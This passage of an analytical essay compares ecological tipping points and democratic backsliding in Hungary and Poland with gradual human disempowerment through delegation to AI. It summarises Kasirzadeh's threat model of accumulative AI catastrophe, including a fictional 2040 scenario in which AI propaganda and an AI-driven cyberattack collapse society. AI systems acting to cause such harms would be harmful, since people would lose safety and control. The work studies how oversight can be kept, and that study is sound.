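Evidence from famous collapses can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated populations under constant conditions and selected 266 that had died out by chance. These populations often showed rising variance and autocorrelation just before extinction, although they were not approaching a threshold. A researcher who studied only past collapses could mistake this for a successful warning.

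Anyone who wanted to monitor human influence this way would also have trouble getting enough data. The simulated population provided 40 measurements, too few to detect most collapses from rising variance. A ministry that began measuring delegation once a year in 2026 would not have 40 figures until 2065. With monthly figures, it would need a little over three years.

### Are thresholds common?

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) poses a broader challenge. It combines 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities. In 23 of the 36, the size of the effect changed with the strength of the environmental pressure. Stronger pressure usually brought larger and more varied effects, but the paper rarely found a level of pressure at which the effects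 suddenly became much larger.

They concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds they can use to manage nature. But their simulations showed that a little variation in the data is enough to hide a real threshold. Other ecologists replied in 2021 that the evidence for thresholds in ecosystems remains valid and that researchers need several methods to study them.

Averaging across many systems can also hide thresholds. If ten lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at different nutrient levels, their average clarity will decline fairly smoothly as nutrients increase. National statistics on delegation to AI could likewise show a steady trend while one office after another abruptly lost the ability to work without it.

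The practical part of Hillebrand's argument still holds despite these replies. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), he warned that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up to a shifting baseline. A society could lose most of its influence without crossing a threshold, so the lack of one wouldn't mean it was safe.

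### Sudden change in societies

Thresholds in societies differ from those in lakes because people hide what they think and watch what others do. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used this behavior to explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments. He argued that many people who disliked their government pretended to support it because opposition was dangerous, and that each had a threshold, the share of the population that had to protest before that person would join.

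In one of his examples, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first protests alone, which makes 10%, and nobody follows. If the second person becomes slightly braver and her threshold falls to 10%, she joins too. That makes 20%, which brings in the third person, and the protest grows until nine of the ten have joined. If the third person's threshold had been 30%, the protest would have stopped at two people, but an outsider could not have told the two societies apart beforehand.

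This fits how East Germans remembered 1989. In a survey four months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. But the theory is hard to test, because researchers can usually infer a person's threshold only after that person has acted.

Damon Centola and colleagues tested a related idea in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, yet each group soon settled on one name.

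The researchers then added people instructed always to use a different name. The group kept the old name when this committed minority made up less than about 25% of its members. When the minority reached about 25%, between 72% and 100% of the group adopted the new name. In one case, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

The 25% figure probably doesn't apply to delegation. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and could switch easily. A quarter of a ministry's managers could not end its use of AI just by refusing to use it themselves, since the ministry would still have contracts to honour and caseworkers to hire. The experiment does show that a minority can appear to be achieving nothing until shortly before it succeeds.

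Social thresholds can therefore speed correction. If most caseworkers in an office privately distrust its AI system but each thinks her colleagues trust it, a secret ballot could change the mood within a day. Jedlička uses bank runs to show how much such beliefs can matter. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

The same process can also speed up delegation to AI. A few enthusiastic managers could make AI decisions normal in a ministry where the other managers have doubts but each assumes no one else does.

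### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of falling resilience to AI. It describes two paths to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. On the "decisive" path, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller AI harms interact and weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse.

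She illustrates this with a fictional world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people no longer trust one another or their governments enough to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have survived the same attack.

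According to Chin, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" describes a similar danger. In complex, tightly connected systems, small failures can interact and cause a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended. Testing one AI product at a time would probably miss these interactions.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that a collapse would be permanent. Most economies recovered, and close connections also help countries aid one another.

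Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the harms really are this complex, and that tracking them requires a network of monitoring bodies, like the regulators who watch for risks to the whole financial system. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which signals would reveal them. Her hypothesis is therefore a reason to check whether resilience is falling, but not yet evidence that it is.

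Her catastrophe also differs from gradual disempowerment because it ends in blackouts and war, while people could lose their influence in a society where the power stays on and the economy grows. The two could still reinforce each other. A country that could no longer run its power grid without AI would recover more slowly from the attack in her story, and people might hand over even more control to get the grid repaired quickly.

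### What would reveal a threshold in human influence

A sudden rise in delegation would not be enough to show that a society has two stable states, because, as Scheffer and colleagues point out, a system can change sharply without having them. They say the best ecological evidence combines repeated shifts, a known feedback and a model that fits the data. Nobody can observe a whole society repeatedly losing and regaining its influence, but researchers could compare the many offices and firms within a country.

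Researchers could start by looking for hysteresis. Suppose housing offices typically automate claims when AI becomes 20% cheaper than caseworkers. If the price of AI later rises, they might switch back as soon as that saving disappears, or only when AI costs 30% more than caseworkers. A wide gap between the two switching points would show that the offices' choice depends on their history as well as on current prices. The price at which they switched back would indicate how much a government might have to pay them to return to caseworkers.

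Another clue would be a split among similar offices facing similar prices. If people decide most claims in some offices and almost none in others, with few offices in between, both arrangements may sustain themselves. But the managers might simply have different preferences, so researchers would also need to check whether caseworkers become less accurate as they decide fewer claims.

The most direct test is to measure how long recovery takes. If the housing office ran its yearly week without AI, it could record how long it took to clear the backlog. If this takes two weeks in the first year, three in the second and seven in the third, the office is becoming more fragile. Recovery can also slow down before a change that people could easily reverse, or because the office has fewer staff, so the trend doesn't prove that a fold is near. In any of these cases, the manager has reason to delay further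 automation.

### Small steps near an unknown threshold

Goodin and Waldner warned that a run of good results need not make the next step safer. If people don't know where a threshold is, each success can make the next step riskier.

Suppose people have delegated 40% of decisions and a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 100%. If they delegate another 5 percentage points, the chance of crossing it is 5 in 60, or about 8%. If they don't cross it and continue, the chance at the next step is 5 in 55, or about 9%. Once they have safely reached 65%, the next step carries a 14% chance. Even if there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists, the risk rises from about 4% at the first step to almost 8% at the last step, from 95% to 100%. Other assumptions would give different numbers, but a run of good results can coincide with growing danger.

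Small steps reduce the total risk here only if people learn something on the way that makes them stop. Otherwise, going from 40% to 70% carries a 50% chance of crossing a threshold that is known to exist, whether people take six steps or one.

However, small steps can give people more time to recover from a mistake. In the fold model, suppose the pressure is 0.38 and someone raises it to 0.39, just past the threshold. The system changes very slowly at first, and it returns to the lower state if people bring the pressure back to 0.3 within about 23 units of time. If the pressure had been raised to 0.5 instead, they would have had only about 2 units.

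A small overshoot pushes back the deadline *T*, which gives people much longer to notice, agree and act. But for most of that time there is little to notice. In the first 16 of those 23 units, *x* moves only from −0.63 to −0.53, and it later jumps above 1. People who wait for obvious harm may use up most of the extra time before they start to act.

Incrementalists can protect themselves without knowing where the threshold is. The variety that Wildavsky recommended helps, because an unexpected collapse would affect only the offices that had automated first. The ministry would have to wait long enough between steps for delayed effects to appear. It could also halt further automation when an office recovered more slowly in the yearly test, even if its ordinary results were still excellent.

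## Gradual democratic backsliding and its reversals

Democratic backsliding is the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. It is the closest political precedent for gradual disempowerment, and political scientists have recorded dozens of cases, including some that people reversed. It is harder for citizens to stop their government than for a ministry to order its offices to stop automating, because the government controls many of the rules and institutions that citizens would use against it.

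In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo observed that coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. Elected leaders more often weakened the checks on their power one at a time and by legal means, which she called executive aggrandizement. A government can usually defend each individual step. Judges have to retire at some age, and many healthy democracies regulate broadcasters, so someone who objects to one change can easily seem to be exaggerating.

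### Hungary, step by step

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. A safeguard required four fifths of members to agree on the rules for drafting a new constitution, but two thirds could delete the safeguard, and Fidesz did so within months.

That autumn, the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments in the public sector. Many Hungarians resented those payments, so this was a very good issue for Fidesz to fight the court on. Parliament took away the court's power to review most tax and budget laws and passed the tax again. Fidesz also changed the rules so that it could nominate constitutional judges without other parties' support, and later enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15.

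Fidesz and its small ally passed a new constitution in 2011 without any opposition votes. Accompanying laws lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which the government said would bring them into line with other public employees. Hundreds of judges had to leave, according to a Reuters report quoted in Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives historiques de 2026 en Hongrie* (2026). In 2012 Hungary's Constitutional Court and the European Union's top court ruled against the change. By then other people held many of the senior posts, and the judges who returned did not always get them back.

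Parliament also halved its own size, which saved money and was popular. The same law gave extra seats to the winner and abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could have united behind the strongest challenger. In 2014, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with 45% of the vote. The left-wing alliance and the far-right party Jobbik won about as many votes combined, but they could not have governed together.

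Opponents had another chance in 2015, when Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election. The following year they blocked a constitutional amendment by two votes. They could now prevent new changes to the constitution, but they would have needed two thirds of the seats to undo the earlier ones. Fidesz regained its two-thirds majority in 2018.

Later that year, owners friendly to the government gave hundreds of news outlets to a single foundation. Antena 3's *Construit să dureze la nesfârșit, desființat în câteva luni* reports that the foundation controlled about 500 outlets, and that Orbán ruled largely by decree from 2020, first because of the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine. In 2022 six opposition parties finally united behind one candidate. Public television gave him five minutes to speak, and Fidesz won by about 20 points.

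The opposition learned to cooperate, but more slowly than Fidesz changed the rules. A united opposition might have denied Fidesz its two-thirds majority in 2014. By 2022 the opposition was competing against a much larger media empire.

### Why voters let it happen

Orbán succeeded partly because many Hungarians supported his policies. Political scientists have tried to explain why voters who value democracy might still keep a government that weakens it.

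Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski show in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (2023) that voters may knowingly accept some backsliding because they find the government attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter values the government's policies 10 points more than its rival's, and each attack on democracy reduces this preference by 3 points. She tolerates three attacks and turns against the government at the fourth. But if each attack also gives the government an advantage worth 3 percentage points of the vote, its opponents then need to be 12 percentage points ahead to win. A voter could therefore have a clear limit and still reach it too late to vote the government out.

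In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato assume that voters judge a leader against what they had come to expect. Voters' expectations move, like a shifting baseline, but the leader can move them deliberately. If he threatens to close a hostile newspaper and then only fines it, readers who had feared the worst may feel relieved. In Grillo and Prato's model, voters' dislike of backsliding can therefore increase such a leader's support, because people who care more about the newspaper feel more relief.

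In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Caterina Chiopris, Monika Nalepa and Georg Vanberg show that voters who are unsure of a leader's intentions may keep an autocrat whose first steps look like ordinary reform, even if they would remove a known autocrat. Suppose voters initially see a 20% chance that their leader is a would-be autocrat. An autocrat would certainly lower the judges' retirement age, and a democrat would do so half the time. After the change, voters should raise their estimate to 33%. Two more changes of the same kind raise it to 50% and then 67%. If voters would remove the leader only above 60%, they wait until the third step, even though they have reasoned correctly throughout.

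Partisanship makes voters even slower to respond. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. They estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would abandon their preferred candidate over such a measure. Most respondents disliked the measures but disliked the other party's policies more. Choosing between hypothetical candidates has no real consequences, but Graham and Svolik found a similarly weak response in a real election in Montana.

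### How Orbán lost and what his successors undid

On April 12, 2026, voters removed Orbán after 16 years. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.18% of the party-list vote and 141 of 199 seats, while Fidesz and its ally won 38.61% and 52 seats, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) reports that Magyar was a Fidesz insider until two years before the election, and his party is centre-right. Conservatives could therefore vote against Orbán without voting for the left. Graham and Svolik's evidence suggests that few of them would have voted for the left to protect democracy.

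Orbán's electoral law then helped his opponents. Gizińska (2026), in *Elections in Hungary*, attributes the size of Tisza's majority to a system that rewards the winner. Tisza won eight more seats than the 133 needed to change the constitution. If seats had been proportional to votes, it would have won about 109, enough to govern but far too few to remove the officials Orbán had left behind. He had filled many top posts years in advance and required a two-thirds vote to dismiss their holders, according to Net.hr's *Orban na koljenima, događa se scenarij na koji nije računao* (2026).

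The new government quickly changed the constitution. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). In July, it passed a much broader amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. According to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*, the amendment ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, widened their court's powers again, and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote. Four constitutional judges had to leave.

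The government also created an office to recover public money. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* reports that the government dissolved 16 foundations and says this returned assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to the state. In May, the European Union announced it would release about $18.4 billion it had frozen under Orbán, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026).

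Hungary could restore institutions partly because it still had people who knew how to run them. The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026) reports that parliament chose András Baka as president in August. Orbán's government had cut short Baka's term as head of the supreme court after he criticised its judicial reforms. The new prosecutor general, elected in November, is a 65-year-old career prosecutor who had recently retired, according to Boursorama's *La Hongrie élit un nouveau procureur général après la chute d'Orban* (2026). Orbán had put loyalists in charge of courts and prosecutors' offices, but people still did the work there, so the country kept training lawyers to do it.

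It is harder to judge whether this restores democracy or only transfers power. Human Rights Watch said the July amendment recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International said Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure. The amendment also bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament or won three parliamentary elections from standing again, which excludes many experienced Fidesz politicians. Baka considered Magyar's approach justified if it led to a new constitutional order. The government calls the amendment temporary and promises to consult the public on a new constitution. It has used the same kind of majority that let Orbán rewrite the rules, so a better test will be whether it accepts new limits on that majority.

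### Poland without the votes

Poland shows what happens when a new government wins an election without gaining the power to change the constitution. The Law and Justice party (PiS), which governed from 2015 to 2023, refused to recognise judges whom the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal and appointed its own instead. It also took control of public broadcasting and of the council that nominates ordinary judges.

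Donald Tusk's coalition won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house in October 2023, short of the 276 it needed to override a veto by President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally. When parliament passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, Duda sent them to the Tribunal, whose judges could then rule on their own replacement. The coalition hoped to win the presidency in June 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won narrowly and can also veto its reforms.

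The government could act faster by ignoring laws and appointments it considered invalid. In December 2023 it used company law to dismiss the managers of public television and radio, bypassing a council that PiS had created. Many people wanted the broadcasters back under independent management, but even some critics of PiS doubted that the dismissals were legal.

The courts are a more serious problem, because the council that PiS reshaped had nominated well over 2,000 judges by 2023. If the government treated all their appointments as invalid, people might challenge years of rulings in divorce, debt and criminal cases. If it accepted the appointments, judges nominated by a body that European courts have found to lack independence would stay in office. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes the general dilemma. Following the rules gives officials from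 the old government time to block reform, while breaking them weakens respect for law and may help the next autocrat.

Democratic backsliding was milder in Poland than in Hungary, but it has been harder to reverse. PiS had governed for half as long as Fidesz and never had the votes to rewrite the constitution. However, its opponents won by a smaller margin than Fidesz's opponents did, and under electoral rules that did not inflate their majority.

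### How often democracies recover

Much of the research on recovery uses ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1, largely from expert surveys. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to identify "democratic turnarounds", in which a country's score falls by at least 0.10 and later rises by at least 0.10, with the rise beginning within five years of the end of the fall. The version published in 2025 calls these episodes "U-turns".

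In an early version of one study, countries reversed 98 declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022, or 48% of the declines that had ended. Since the mid-1990s, the share has been almost 70% (32 of 46). Of all the reversals, 93% restored the old level of democracy or surpassed it, and the average one began about five years after the decline started. The published version, with data to 2023, puts the shares of declines reversed at 52% for the whole period and 73% since the mid-1990s.

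These figures probably make slow erosion look easier to reverse than it is. Another 40 declines were still under way in 2022. If none of them reversed, the recent share would drop from almost 70% to about 37%. The five-year rule also excludes slow recoveries, such as Argentina's return to democracy in 1983, which began six years after the decline ended. And the list includes countries that recovered from coups and foreign occupation, such as the Netherlands after the Second World War, although an occupation is easier to recognize than slow erosion.

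Declines that begin in democracies are a closer comparison. Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) found that democracies are fairly good at avoiding a serious decline, but that only about one in five survives a decline once it has begun. Strong courts and a history of democracy helped countries both avoid declines and survive them, while wealth only helped countries avoid them. Nord and Lindberg (2025) report a similar survival rate for declines since 1994, with democracy breaking down in 40 of the 49 cases whose outcome is known.

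However, countries often return to democracy after a breakdown. Nord and Lindberg found that 46% of declines that began in democracies were followed by a U-turn back to democracy. Researchers who ask different questions get very different results.

| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | 204 finished declines, in democracies and autocracies, 1900–2022 | 48% reversed |
| Nord and Lindberg | 99 declines that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | 46% reversed after a breakdown |
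| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries that backslid since 1990 | 4 countries reversed the decline |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 21 returns to democracy since 1994 | 2 lasted five years, 5 were too recent to judge |

The third row comes from *Alarm or Caution* (Somer and McCoy, 2026), which covers gradual erosion under elected governments. Its 16% is therefore the figure most relevant to gradual disempowerment, although it rests on few cases. The paper came out four days before Hungary's election.

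Bianchi and colleagues doubt that many recoveries last. They studied countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back, and asked whether each kept its new level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, about four in five did. Since then, leaving out five recent cases, 14 of 16 have failed to. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

Bianchi and colleagues use a strict test. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, half the fall that Nord and colleagues require before they record a decline, so some of the 14 may have become less democratic without returning to autocracy. But the reasons Bianchi and colleagues give for failure are plausible. Officials appointed by the old government obstruct reform, foreign support for democracy has weakened, and new leaders find the powers they inherit useful. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema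 won the presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had imprisoned him. He decriminalised criticism of the president, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organising.

### Whether the decline is real

Andrew Little and Anne Meng question how much backsliding there has been. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked at things anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that alarming news may have made experts rate countries more harshly, so a country's rating could fall even if its institutions had not changed. They could not rule out that leaders had switched to subtler methods that only experts would notice.

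V-Dem's researchers replied that they had found little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts, and that the countable indicators miss much of what matters. Michael Miller objected that election results are too crude a measure for countries that are still democracies. In Hungary, for example, someone who counted only election results from 2010 to 2022 would have seen a popular party win four times in a row and might have missed what it did to courts and newspapers.

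Levitsky and Way (2023) argue in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* that most of the countries that became democracies between 1975 and 2000 have remained democratic, partly because autocratic rule is hard to consolidate. Hungarian elections still worked in 2026 in the sense that Orbán could lose, and he congratulated Magyar on the night. But an election that a government can lose may still be unfair, and Fidesz's opponents won this one by almost 15 points.

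The dispute also affects the recovery rates, because researchers calculate them from the same ratings. If experts overreact to a worrying government and then to its defeat, their ratings will show a larger U-turn than the one that occurred. This problem is smallest in cases such as Hungary, where anyone can check which laws changed.

*Global Challenges to Democracy* reports that V-Dem's count of democracies fell from 100 in 2011 to 91 in 2023. V-Dem's 2025 report counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, and found that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic.

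### How far the comparison with AI holds

Delegation to AI is hard to resist for the same reasons as democratic backsliding. Each step is usually lawful and has a sensible defence, and people who object early have little evidence to point to. Models of backsliding also apply to delegation. Citizens may accept less control in return for better services, as in Luo and Przeworski's model. Caseworkers who expected the housing office to dismiss everyone may be relieved when it keeps five of them. A claimant who cannot tell where automation will lead is much like a voter who cannot tell what a leader intends.

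Gradual AI disempowerment differs from Orbán's rule in one way that makes it easier to correct. Orbán wanted to stay in power and used the state to weaken anyone who might remove him, whereas most managers who adopt AI only want to clear a backlog. A manager who becomes convinced that adopting it was a mistake can reverse the decision without losing her freedom or her career. Companies that profit from AI will resist, but they do not control the police.

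However, countries that recovered from backsliding usually had three advantages that people may lack as they delegate more to AI. One is that people could identify who was responsible. Hungarians who disliked the courts, the television news and the corruption could blame Orbán for all of it, and Magyar's most popular promise was to dismantle his system. Nobody designs gradual disempowerment in this way. Thousands of managers each delegate a little, and voting out a minister does not change how their offices work. Poland shows how little can change when voters remove the leader but other people keep his system running.

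Another is an election that can remove whoever is responsible. Nord and Lindberg note that voters usually stop a decline by voting out the government, while attempts to remove it by irregular means are the most likely to end in a breakdown. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* also finds that such leaders most often leave office through elections. Citizens can still elect a government that promises to limit AI, but they don't vote on how an insurer settles claims. An election also decides many questions at once, so a voter who wants human caseworkers may have to accept a tax policy she opposes.

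The third is a state that needs its people. Orbán depended on taxpayers, civil servants, police officers and soldiers. Every government in the studies of recovery, as in the evidence from oil states, needed people to carry out its orders, so the recovery rate is not evidence of what would happen under a government that did not.

These studies therefore don't show that gradual disempowerment has a roughly even chance of reversal. A simple calculation illustrates how far that chance could fall if the conditions for recovery weakened. Suppose recovery requires people to identify who is responsible, to remove them, and to have enough leverage to make the change last, and suppose each of these independently has a probability of 0.8. The chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, which is close to the historical rate. If one probability is halved, the chance falls to about 26%, and if all three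 are halved, it falls to about 6%. The probabilities are invented, and in reality the three conditions would affect one another, but if any of them were indispensable and absent, the chance would be zero.

Drawing on Williamson, Akor and Edgell (2024), Nord and Lindberg report in *Democracy in Trouble* that when democracies survive a decline, the leader has typically made serious errors, such as mismanaging the economy or allowing corruption at the top. Magyar likewise campaigned against a government that, in his words, had made Hungary one of the European Union's poorest and most corrupt members. Visible failure did much to bring about these reversals, as it did when firms brought staff back. If an AI system performed well, there would be no such failure to prompt a correction, which is another reason for caution.

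Governments could make it easier to reverse the delegation of decisions to AI. A law could make a named official answerable for each type of decision a ministry delegates, so that people know whom to blame. Each new parliament could also be required to vote on whether to continue those delegations, separately from the rest of a party's programme. Neither rule would make the state depend on its people. To do that, the state would have to keep people in the posts that carry out its decisions, including enough caseworkers in a housing office that one of them might object publicly, as the judge András Baka did in Hungary.
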